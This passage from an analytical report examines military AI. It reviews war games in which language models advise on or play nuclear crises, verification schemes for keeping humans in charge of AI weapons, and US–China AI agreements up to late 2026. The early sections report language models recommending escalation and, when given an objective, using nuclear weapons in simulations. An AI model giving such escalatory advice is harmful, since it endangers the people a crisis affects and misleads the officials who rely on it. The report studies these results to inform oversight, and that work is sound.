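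Readers could easily count the 2024 experiment twice, because Schneider co-authored it and OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* describes her games with the same five models. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". Her remark summarizes those models' behavior well, but it is not additional evidence.

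Later work suggests that the tendency to escalate is easier to change than the headlines implied. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to the design of an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation. It concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment shows only that users can easily lower *m* in a game researchers already understand. In practice, staff would have to apply the changes every time, including in a crisis that no one had tested.

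Models also give different advice to different countries. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS, an American think tank, published a test of seven models on foreign-policy scenarios. Some models were clearly more escalatory than others, and they tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Atalan and Reynolds advise security agencies to tailor models to their own strategic needs in a related commentary, *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*. Tailoring could remove an unwanted bias, but an agency could also use it to make a model agree with its own views.

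### Is it the model or the goal?

Researchers disagree about what causes the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts models learn from, which contain far more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. They also stress that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a war.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI escalation in war games comes from the design of the games. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When Red received new tactical nuclear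 weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used.

The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a list. This would be cheap compared with a human war game, and it seems the most useful next experiment with models alone.

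If goals turn out to be the cause, that shouldn't reassure militaries much, because a commander who asks software for advice normally gives it an objective. The version in which Red used nuclear weapons is therefore closer to military practice than the two calm ones. But overseers could then ask the same model for advice with and without the objective, or add the goal of avoiding nuclear use, and see how much the recommendations change.

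### Human experts compared with models

To judge whether an AI adviser makes a crisis worse, researchers also need to know what people would do in the same situation. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had national-security experts play a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play it by simulating teams of such experts. They reported 214 experts in the preprint and 107 in the published version.

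The humans and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also changed depending on whether they first simulated a discussion among the players or stated the team's actions directly. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly responded to one another. The models also did not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences, so they could not be used to compare a cautious president's team with a reckless one's.

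A smaller exercise had the opposite result. In December 2023 George Mason University ran a Taiwan Strait game developed at Stanford. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team was at times aggressive in trying to coerce China, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more reactive and defensive. In the formula, *m* was probably lower than *h*, and people who followed the AI would have escalated less. One game can't establish that this is typical, but it does show that humans with a veto are not always more cautious than the AI.

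Officers may soon train against AI as well as take advice from it. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game set in the Arctic in which AI played Russia against a NATO team. The game's designers wanted to know whether the AI could pursue a coherent strategy and stay within limits on escalation. If such opponents escalate more readily than real Russian leaders would, officers who train against them may come to expect too much escalation in a real crisis.

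### Do people follow escalatory advice?

Several games with human players have dealt with AI or related technologies, but most did not test advice. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the oldest, which is set in a future where AI and autonomous weapons are widespread. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and the researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The game is mainly of historical interest because it came before today's language models, so people had to imagine how the machines would behave.

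Schneider's best-documented crisis game, reported with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), had 580 players and examined cyber operations against nuclear command. Some teams could break into their rival's nuclear command networks, and some learned that their own were vulnerable. Players who feared for their networks did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but vulnerability made some teams more willing to delegate or automate launch authority. Players who were confident in their cyber weapon tended to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. The results suggest that misplaced confidence is more dangerous than fear, and they support Horowitz's claim that insecure states are more tempted by automation.

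CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national-security experience. The researchers varied what players knew about how extensively a rival power had integrated AI into its security institutions. This is a good way to study how leaders react to a rival's AI, but it doesn't show whether they would overrule their own AI systems.

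The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the exercise that comes closest to testing this. Midway through a simulated Taiwan crisis, the organisers offered experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it would recommend one action over another. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human specialists in the room.

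This is how overseers should behave, and it suggests that *a* may be low when experienced people know they are dealing with an AI. However, the experts never had to accept or reject a real recommendation, and their questions took time that leaders in a crisis might not have. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of other research on targeting decisions, which even found that people distrusted the algorithm too much, especially when many civilians might die.

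People may be far less critical of AI advice when it reaches them inside an ordinary report, as it did with the Chinese ship. Schneider, a former intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident without knowing. A game that gives players a clearly labelled assistant would therefore leave out part of the problem.

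A direct test would put teams of officers through the same crisis and randomly assign each team a cautious AI adviser, an escalatory one or none. Half the teams would face a deadline, and some would receive the AI's conclusions inside ordinary reports. The test would be expensive because it would need many players. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in escalation from 10 to 25 per cent of teams, researchers would need about 100 teams for each condition they compared. With five people to a team, comparing two conditions would take about 1,000 players, nearly twice as many as in Schneider's cyber games. Smaller studies could still detect larger effects.

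### From the game to a real crisis

War game players know that nobody will die, which could make them more reckless than real leaders. League and Dawson note that war games give players a strong bias towards action. Someone who gives up a day to play a crisis game probably wants something to happen. Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players also lack much of that fear, yet in Pauly's records they still avoided nuclear weapons, so fear of dying cannot fully explain human restraint.

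Results for particular models also go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when Payne's paper appeared, and newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. The models in the 2024 experiment are older still. A military that wants to know how its AI adviser behaves has to test the version it uses and repeat the test after each update.

League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so running a thousand games would measure its behaviour precisely without showing whether that behaviour is sensible. Researchers would have to check it against something outside the model, and there has never been a nuclear war to compare it with. They could use historical crises instead, but models have been trained on accounts of those. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened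 earlier in the game. A model that handles the Cuban missile crisis well may just be reproducing the outcome from its training data.

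## Can one state check that another keeps people in charge of its AI?

A military can test its own AI advisers in war games, but it can't test its rival's or see whether the rival's officers overrule them. If two states promised each other to keep people in charge of their AI, each would want verification, meaning evidence of compliance that the other side could not easily fake. Without it, the promise would not change the prisoner's dilemma over deployment.

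### Why a human decision is hard to see

Inspectors can count missiles, because missiles are large and their numbers change slowly. They can also see whether a drone is armed. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings are visible from outside. But the same armed drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending only on its software.

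Inspecting a state's software would not establish whether people remain in charge of its AI. Armed forces would find inspections far too intrusive, and even if they allowed them, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

Keeping people in charge can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence:

- Authorisation: a person ordered or approved a particular act.
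- Judgement: that person had enough time and information to decide whether the act was right.
- Limits: a state keeps its AI development or use within an agreed boundary, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model.

A state can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if a person made the final decision at Minab, as David Petraeus believes, the strike was authorised, but on outdated information.

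### Sealed records of attacks

Since nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon will wait for a person, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking attacks afterwards. Their scheme covers remotely operated weapons under a treaty that bans autonomous ones:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
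2. Software converts the record into a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed even one bit of the record. Nobody can work back from the hash to the record.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
4. Straight after the attack, the station sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which has noted when the weapon fired.
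5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits.
6. Months later, the organisation can ask for the full record of an attack, compute its hash again and compare the two.

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the station sealed it. If the weapon fired after the command and holds the station's hash, the two were in contact and the command could have caused the shot. However, the record may have been false from the start. For example, a state could let software issue the command while someone sat at the controls for the camera. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving which person gave a command is difficult. They suggest that operators and commanders carry physical keys, without which the weapon won't work.

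The hashes would be useless to a spy, but the full records would reveal sensors and tactics. Altmann would therefore have the organisation wait for the records until they no longer affect the fighting, probably no more than about a year.

The records also give some evidence of whether the operator exercised judgement, because they show what the operator saw and when the command came. A long run of 20-second approvals, like those that Israeli officers described in Gaza, would stand out. But a commander who knew that inspectors measured time could tell operators to leave each target on the screen for 20 minutes while they did other work.

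Gubrud and Altmann would set a much stricter standard, under which a commander must have enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. A strike planned with Maven would probably fail to meet this standard, so the United States would be unlikely to accept the standard.

Most of the technology for sealed records exists. Armed forces already record their remote attacks, and hashing software is widely used. Altmann says the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat and separate rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. He was calling for this work eleven years after the original proposal, which supports his view that the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

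Sealed records might also help after an unexplained incident. A government that said its drone had malfunctioned could open the record and show that no operator had sent a command. But an officer who switched the drone to autonomous mode and gave the order by telephone would leave the same record, so a missing command is only weak evidence of an accident.

### How many records would inspectors have to check?

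A treaty organisation could not read every record, so it would pick some at random. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rule, the chance that *n* random checks find no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent of records break the rule, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation.

| Share of records that break the rule | Chance that 300 checks find a violation | Chance that 3,000 checks find a violation |
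|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

Sampling can therefore show with fairly few checks that a state does not routinely leave people out, but is a poor way to find rare breaches. The total number of records hardly matters if it is large. Checking 300 records out of a million is nearly as informative as checking 300 out of 10,000.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the 95 per cent falls to 78 per cent. Inspectors may also see violations where there are none. If they misread 1 per cent of compliant records as violations, 300 checks on a fully compliant state have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. A vague rule such as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" would invite disputes over what counts as a violation. The two states could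 more easily agree on whether an identified operator sent a command before the weapon fired.

### Missing records and breaches in a crisis

Inspectors who check a sample of records can miss violations if the set they sample from is incomplete. If 100 out of 10,000 attacks broke the rule and the state hid those 100 records, inspectors could read all the other 9,900 and find no violations.

Gubrud and Altmann would have states register every remotely operated weapon and fit each one with a glass box to reveal any shot fired without a matching command. This would miss unregistered weapons, but inspectors could start from the attacks instead of the records. An attacked state knows where and when the weapons hit, so it could demand the record of that attack. If the treaty treated a missing record as a violation, the attacker would gain little by hiding it. This should work for missile strikes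 but less well for cyber operations, which the victim may not notice, as Services Australia didn't notice OpenAI's agent.

None of this helps against a state that follows the rule until a crisis. It could fly its drones under human control for ten years, pass every check, and load autonomous software on the first day of a war. The earlier records would all be genuine, and the war might be over before inspectors could ask for the wartime records.

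The state need not have planned this from the start. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty, which they call the "type shift" problem, is that evidence of what a government wants today may be a poor guide to what it will want later, because leaders and their aims change. A state's promise to keep people in charge of its AI has the same weakness.

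Gubrud and Altmann argue that preparations for a sudden switch would be hard to hide, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing. They are probably right about a swarm designed to attack warships. The argument is weaker for a drone meant to keep operating when jamming cuts its radio link, because its owner has an ordinary reason to test it without an operator. Gubrud and Altmann would also exempt some defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, so some tests of automatic fire would remain legal.

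### Checking the chips

Limits on AI development call for other methods. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals focus on those.

One method is remote attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and configuration to someone elsewhere. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes hardware that measures the firmware (the chip's basic software) as it starts up and signs the result with a protected key. The person checking the signature learns that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. Attestation alone reveals little about the work the chip is doing. The chip could be translating letters or ranking targets, and the signature would not show whether an officer had read the ranking.

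A meter inside the chip would reveal more by counting the operations the chip performs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that cloud providers' billing records are usable now, but on-chip metering still needs research. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but they were built for debugging and can be accessed through the firmware, so they offer weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper meters, and that widespread use would take another four years. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, the standard used in international nuclear inspections, rather than require tamper-proof hardware.

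States would also have to trust whoever made the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a separate processor to each AI chip so that the chip's owner can make verifiable claims about what the chip has done. China would have reason to suspect an American design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest using two processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if the processors' outputs differ. Exploiting a hidden flaw in one processor would then require a matching flaw in the other.

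They would also test one finished device in every 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sampling formula gives a 63 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one. This sampling is useful against a state that needs thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model. But one altered device may be enough to steal a model, and the sample would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it.

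Monitoring equipment could also sit outside the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, which intercept the data chips send each other, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. Analysts would compare the readings with the work the owner had declared. Both devices could fit existing chips, and the raw data could stay confidential, but they still need research. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested this software against an owner who disguises the work.

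Baker and colleagues designed these methods for thousands of chips running for months. They don't cover the small computer on a drone, so they can help enforce limits on AI development but not human control of each weapon.

### Inspecting data centres

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rely on inspectors until better chips exist. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would have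 continuing physical access to them. The agreement would also use intelligence, challenge inspections and reports from whistleblowers to find hidden chips.

Inspections of this kind could show where a state's declared chips are and whether their use stays within the training limit. They would also reveal the location and size of much of the state's computing, and perhaps details of its models.

Some states would probably exclude their most sensitive sites. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) warns that states may not open military data centres, which would leave rivals unable to tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power was off. This would be convincing, but the state would lose all use of the chips. A military that relied on them for defence would be least willing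 to do this in a crisis, when its rival most wanted reassurance.

A limit on training also weakens as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes ten times the permitted computing power. Training an equally capable model would fit under the limit in about 25 months at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too, but inspectors would find it harder to check what researchers are working on than to count chips.

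A bigger problem for checking human oversight is that a few chips are enough to run a leading model, while training one may take 10,000 to 100,000, according to Barnett. Inspectors could enforce a training limit perfectly and still miss such a model approving targets in a command post.

### Intelligence and open sources

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent. Baker and colleagues count this as one of six "layers" of verification, along with chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers and interviews. States have long used such intelligence, but third parties find it hard to check. A government that learned from a spy that its rival had removed human operators might be unable to prove it without exposing the spy.

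Public information is easier to share. Bollinger and colleagues found that procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are easy to collect and can show how an institution's use of AI is changing. But they conclude that open sources can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Outsiders see less of an AI system when it runs on its owner's machines instead of a commercial cloud, as the most sensitive military systems usually do. Open sources would also reassure Beijing about Washington more than Washington about Beijing, because the United States discloses more.

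Speed might also reveal that a weapon is autonomous. Altmann suggests that inspectors could demand records when a force reacts suspiciously fast, or when a swarm splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Bollinger and colleagues rate activity at an inhuman pace as weak evidence because it is easy to mimic. An autonomous weapon could also wait a few seconds before firing to seem human-controlled, but it would then lose some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive to armed forces.

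### Whistleblowers and interviews

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that someone reports it within a year is 87 per cent when 100 people know and 10 per cent when only five do. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose the training of a forbidden model, which would take many people, than a change to a weapon's software, which might take a handful.

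Insiders may be the best source on how people exercise judgement, though. They were the source of both the Gaza allegation and the story of the Chinese ship, and no sensor would have shown how carefully anyone had checked the targets or the report. But those insiders could talk to journalists, and a Chinese or Russian officer would take a much greater risk by doing the same.

Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public reporting programmes. They also propose interviews in which inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff accounts. Such interviews have precedents, but a well-prepared group could lie successfully. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.

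### How growing computing power weakens an agreement

Even good monitoring might support an agreement for only a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Neither improves its AI during the pause, but both keep installing chips, doubling their computing power every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. This leaves the leader less time to respond, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

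Gan, an economist, combines this with a game. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond, but 1.0 if the other discovers the cheating in time and restarts its own programme. If the probability of discovery in time is *d*, cheating is worth 1.0*d* + 3.2(1 − *d*) on average. This equals the 2.5 from complying when *d* is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

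Monitoring must therefore have at least a 32 per cent chance of exposing a secret advance before the follower catches up. If catching up takes less time, inspectors must work more intensively to keep that chance, and monitoring costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, the agreement works only if catching up takes at least 6.89 months.

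| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same verified safety research would extend it to month 25.5, because a safer agreement is worth more to both. More equal rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months, so there would be no agreement at the original monitoring cost.

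These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of payoffs or the price of monitoring. Deterrence in the model is also weak protection, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself, even though in the model the leader would restart and still reach the final level of AI first. The general result is more convincing than the dates, and it held in most of Gan's variations. It depends on growth in computing power, which the model takes as given, so an agreement that limited new chips as well as new models should last longer.

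Gan's model suggests why promises to keep people in charge of weapons would be harder to enforce, although it does not cover such promises. The required intensity of monitoring is inversely proportional to the time in which discovering a violation is still useful. If removing human operators gave a state a decisive advantage within a day instead of 6.89 months, monitoring would have to be about 200 times as intensive. States could still punish a violation later, which the model leaves out, but that would do little to help a country that had already lost.

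### Is verification impossible?

Sceptics think that such problems rule out verification altogether. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Altmann quotes a US national commission on AI, which called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but also recommended looking for technical solutions. The sceptics are right about one kind of promise, since Altmann himself says that it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone can't attack autonomously.

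States do keep some agreements that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann give the ban on blinding lasers as an example. This example is not very encouraging, because armies could do without those lasers more easily than without fast, jam-resistant drones.

The START treaty of 1991 is a better precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear warheads, which satellites could not count because they were inside the missiles. The treaty therefore counted each type of missile as carrying a set number of warheads. Each side could make up to ten visits a year to look inside the front of a missile and check that it carried no more than that number. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

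By the sampling formula, ten random inspections would have an 89 per cent chance of finding a violation if a fifth of the missiles carried too many warheads, but only a 10 per cent chance if one in 100 did. The treaty could work even if inspectors missed small violations, because each side had thousands of warheads and a few more would not have let it disarm the other. Gan notes that an American assessment of START treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having time to respond as separate questions. Verification therefore only had to catch large violations in time to respond.

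In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann similarly argue that sealed records, inspections and national intelligence together should reveal any violation large enough to threaten a state's security. Six independent methods that each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation would together have a 98 per cent chance. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but some could fail together. A government could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews by frightening its staff, or keep out both inspectors and sensors by closing a military site.

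The comparison with START is weakest on timing. Loading extra warheads onto hundreds of missiles would have taken months of visible work, whereas a software update could remove human control from a whole fleet overnight. Inspectors might therefore have no chance to catch a violation before it became strategically important. Partial verification is more promising for large training runs, which take months and thousands of chips, and for establishing who authorised an attack that has already happened.

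Altmann suggests that states could start sealing their records of attacks voluntarily, without a treaty, and give the hashes to a trusted intermediary. A state accused of an autonomous attack could then produce the original record, and the intermediary could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since it was sealed. The accuser would still have to decide whether to believe the record's contents.

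## Which agreements and crisis channels exist, and would they work?

Two states that cannot inspect each other's software can still agree on how their forces will behave when they meet and whom to call when something goes wrong. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures. They include notifications, hotlines and codes of conduct, which reduce mistrust and misreading without limiting anyone's forces. Proposals for AI often borrow from two arrangements between Washington and Moscow, one for warships and one for the computer date change at the start of 2000.

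### Rules for warships at close quarters

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet destroyers two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Under the agreement, a ship watching the other navy must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews must not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. They must also signal their manoeuvres with agreed codes. Each side gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft, and officers from both navies meet every year to review recent incidents.

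The agreement doesn't limit how many ships either side has or where they sail. Captains had their own reasons to follow it, since a collision could sink either ship, and each could see from the bridge whether the other was complying. The two navies handled complaints directly, so admirals could settle them without a public quarrel. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets crowded into the Mediterranean and mostly kept to the rules.

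The agreement did less to prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest their passage through waters that Moscow claimed.

### Watching for false warnings together

Many older computers stored years as two digits, and nobody could be sure how missile-warning systems would handle the change from 99 to 00. So American and Russian officers sat together at an air force base in Colorado from late December 1999 until mid-January 2000. They watched launch data from American sensors, and the Russians had direct lines to Moscow. If a screen in Russia had shown an attack, officers there could have asked colleagues in Colorado whether the American sensors had detected it too.

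Russia fired short-range missiles at targets in Chechnya that night, and American sensors detected them without causing alarm. No false warning occurred, so the centre was not tested on the problem it was built to handle. But the centre does show that two nuclear rivals can share warning data when they fear the same technical fault.

In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow. It never opened, at first because officials could not agree on who would pay taxes and bear liability for the building work. Unlike the temporary centre, it had no fixed deadline, so the two governments could keep postponing it. They could postpone a channel for AI accidents in the same way, because those accidents have no fixed date either.

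### What states have agreed about AI

| Date | Arrangement | Support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, revised that November | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Voluntary |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | United States and China | Covers only the decision to use them |
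| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command | 115 for, 8 against and 44 abstaining in committee | Not binding, and most nuclear powers voted against |
| February 2026 | Declaration of the third summit on responsible military AI | 35 of the 85 states attending | Neither the United States nor China signed |
| September 2026 | US–China incident channel and AI dialogue | United States and China | No published start date or list of incidents |
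| November 2026 | New mandate for UN talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention, by consensus | Legal force undecided |

The Political Declaration, an American initiative, comes closest to addressing the everyday causes of the oversight gap. States that endorse it promise to train people to understand the limits of AI systems, to test the systems across their expected uses, and to keep the ability to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the revised text omits that passage.

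Joe Biden and Xi Jinping partly closed this gap in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment, so neither can disown it, which is true of few commitments on this subject. However, a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would not break the commitment, because a human would still have made the decision.

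The General Assembly resolution went further, urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of command systems that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons, so they probably voted no more because they dislike the UN telling them how to run their nuclear forces than because they want to automate them.

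Support at the summits on responsible military AI has shrunk. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, and the United States also withheld its endorsement at the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain.

### The autonomous weapons talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's seventh review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) reports that government experts had agreed beforehand on the elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status.

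Brazil, Austria and five other states wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

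The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

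States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a similar one on autonomous weapons would probably leave out some of the countries whose forces are most likely to meet in a crisis.

Even a binding protocol that every major power joined would cover only part of the danger. The convention exists to prevent excessive suffering and indiscriminate harm, so its negotiators think mainly about who or what a weapon hits. Limits on where and how long an autonomous weapon may operate would also keep some drones away from a rival's ships, but they wouldn't address a chatbot's mistake in an intelligence report or an AI agent inside a foreign network.

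### The US–China channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The US kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

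Days later Xi visited Washington, and the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American side said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, September 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). More importantly, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom points out.

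In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a work in progress. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before flying to China, he said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

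The presidents discussed AI before the November deadline, but it is unclear whether their officials held the promised session of the dialogue, because the published accounts of Shenzhen don't mention one. By 4 December neither government had announced that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

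### What did Trump and Xi agree about military AI?

On his return, Bessent made a larger claim in a television interview on 20 November. He gave two versions of an agreement between the presidents, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One was that humans would "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation" would start without human involvement.

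The first version would cover the choice of individual targets and perhaps automatic missile defences. The second would change almost nothing, because no government lets software start a major operation. People ordered both the American campaign against Iran and the boarding of the Chinese ship that officials called off in the spring, so both would comply with the second version.

Xi's reported words were broader and did not mention military operations, and the two governments have not published a joint text. Chinese and American officers could therefore do quite different things while both believing they were following the agreement. Trump proposed joint safeguards at a press conference that day and also said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

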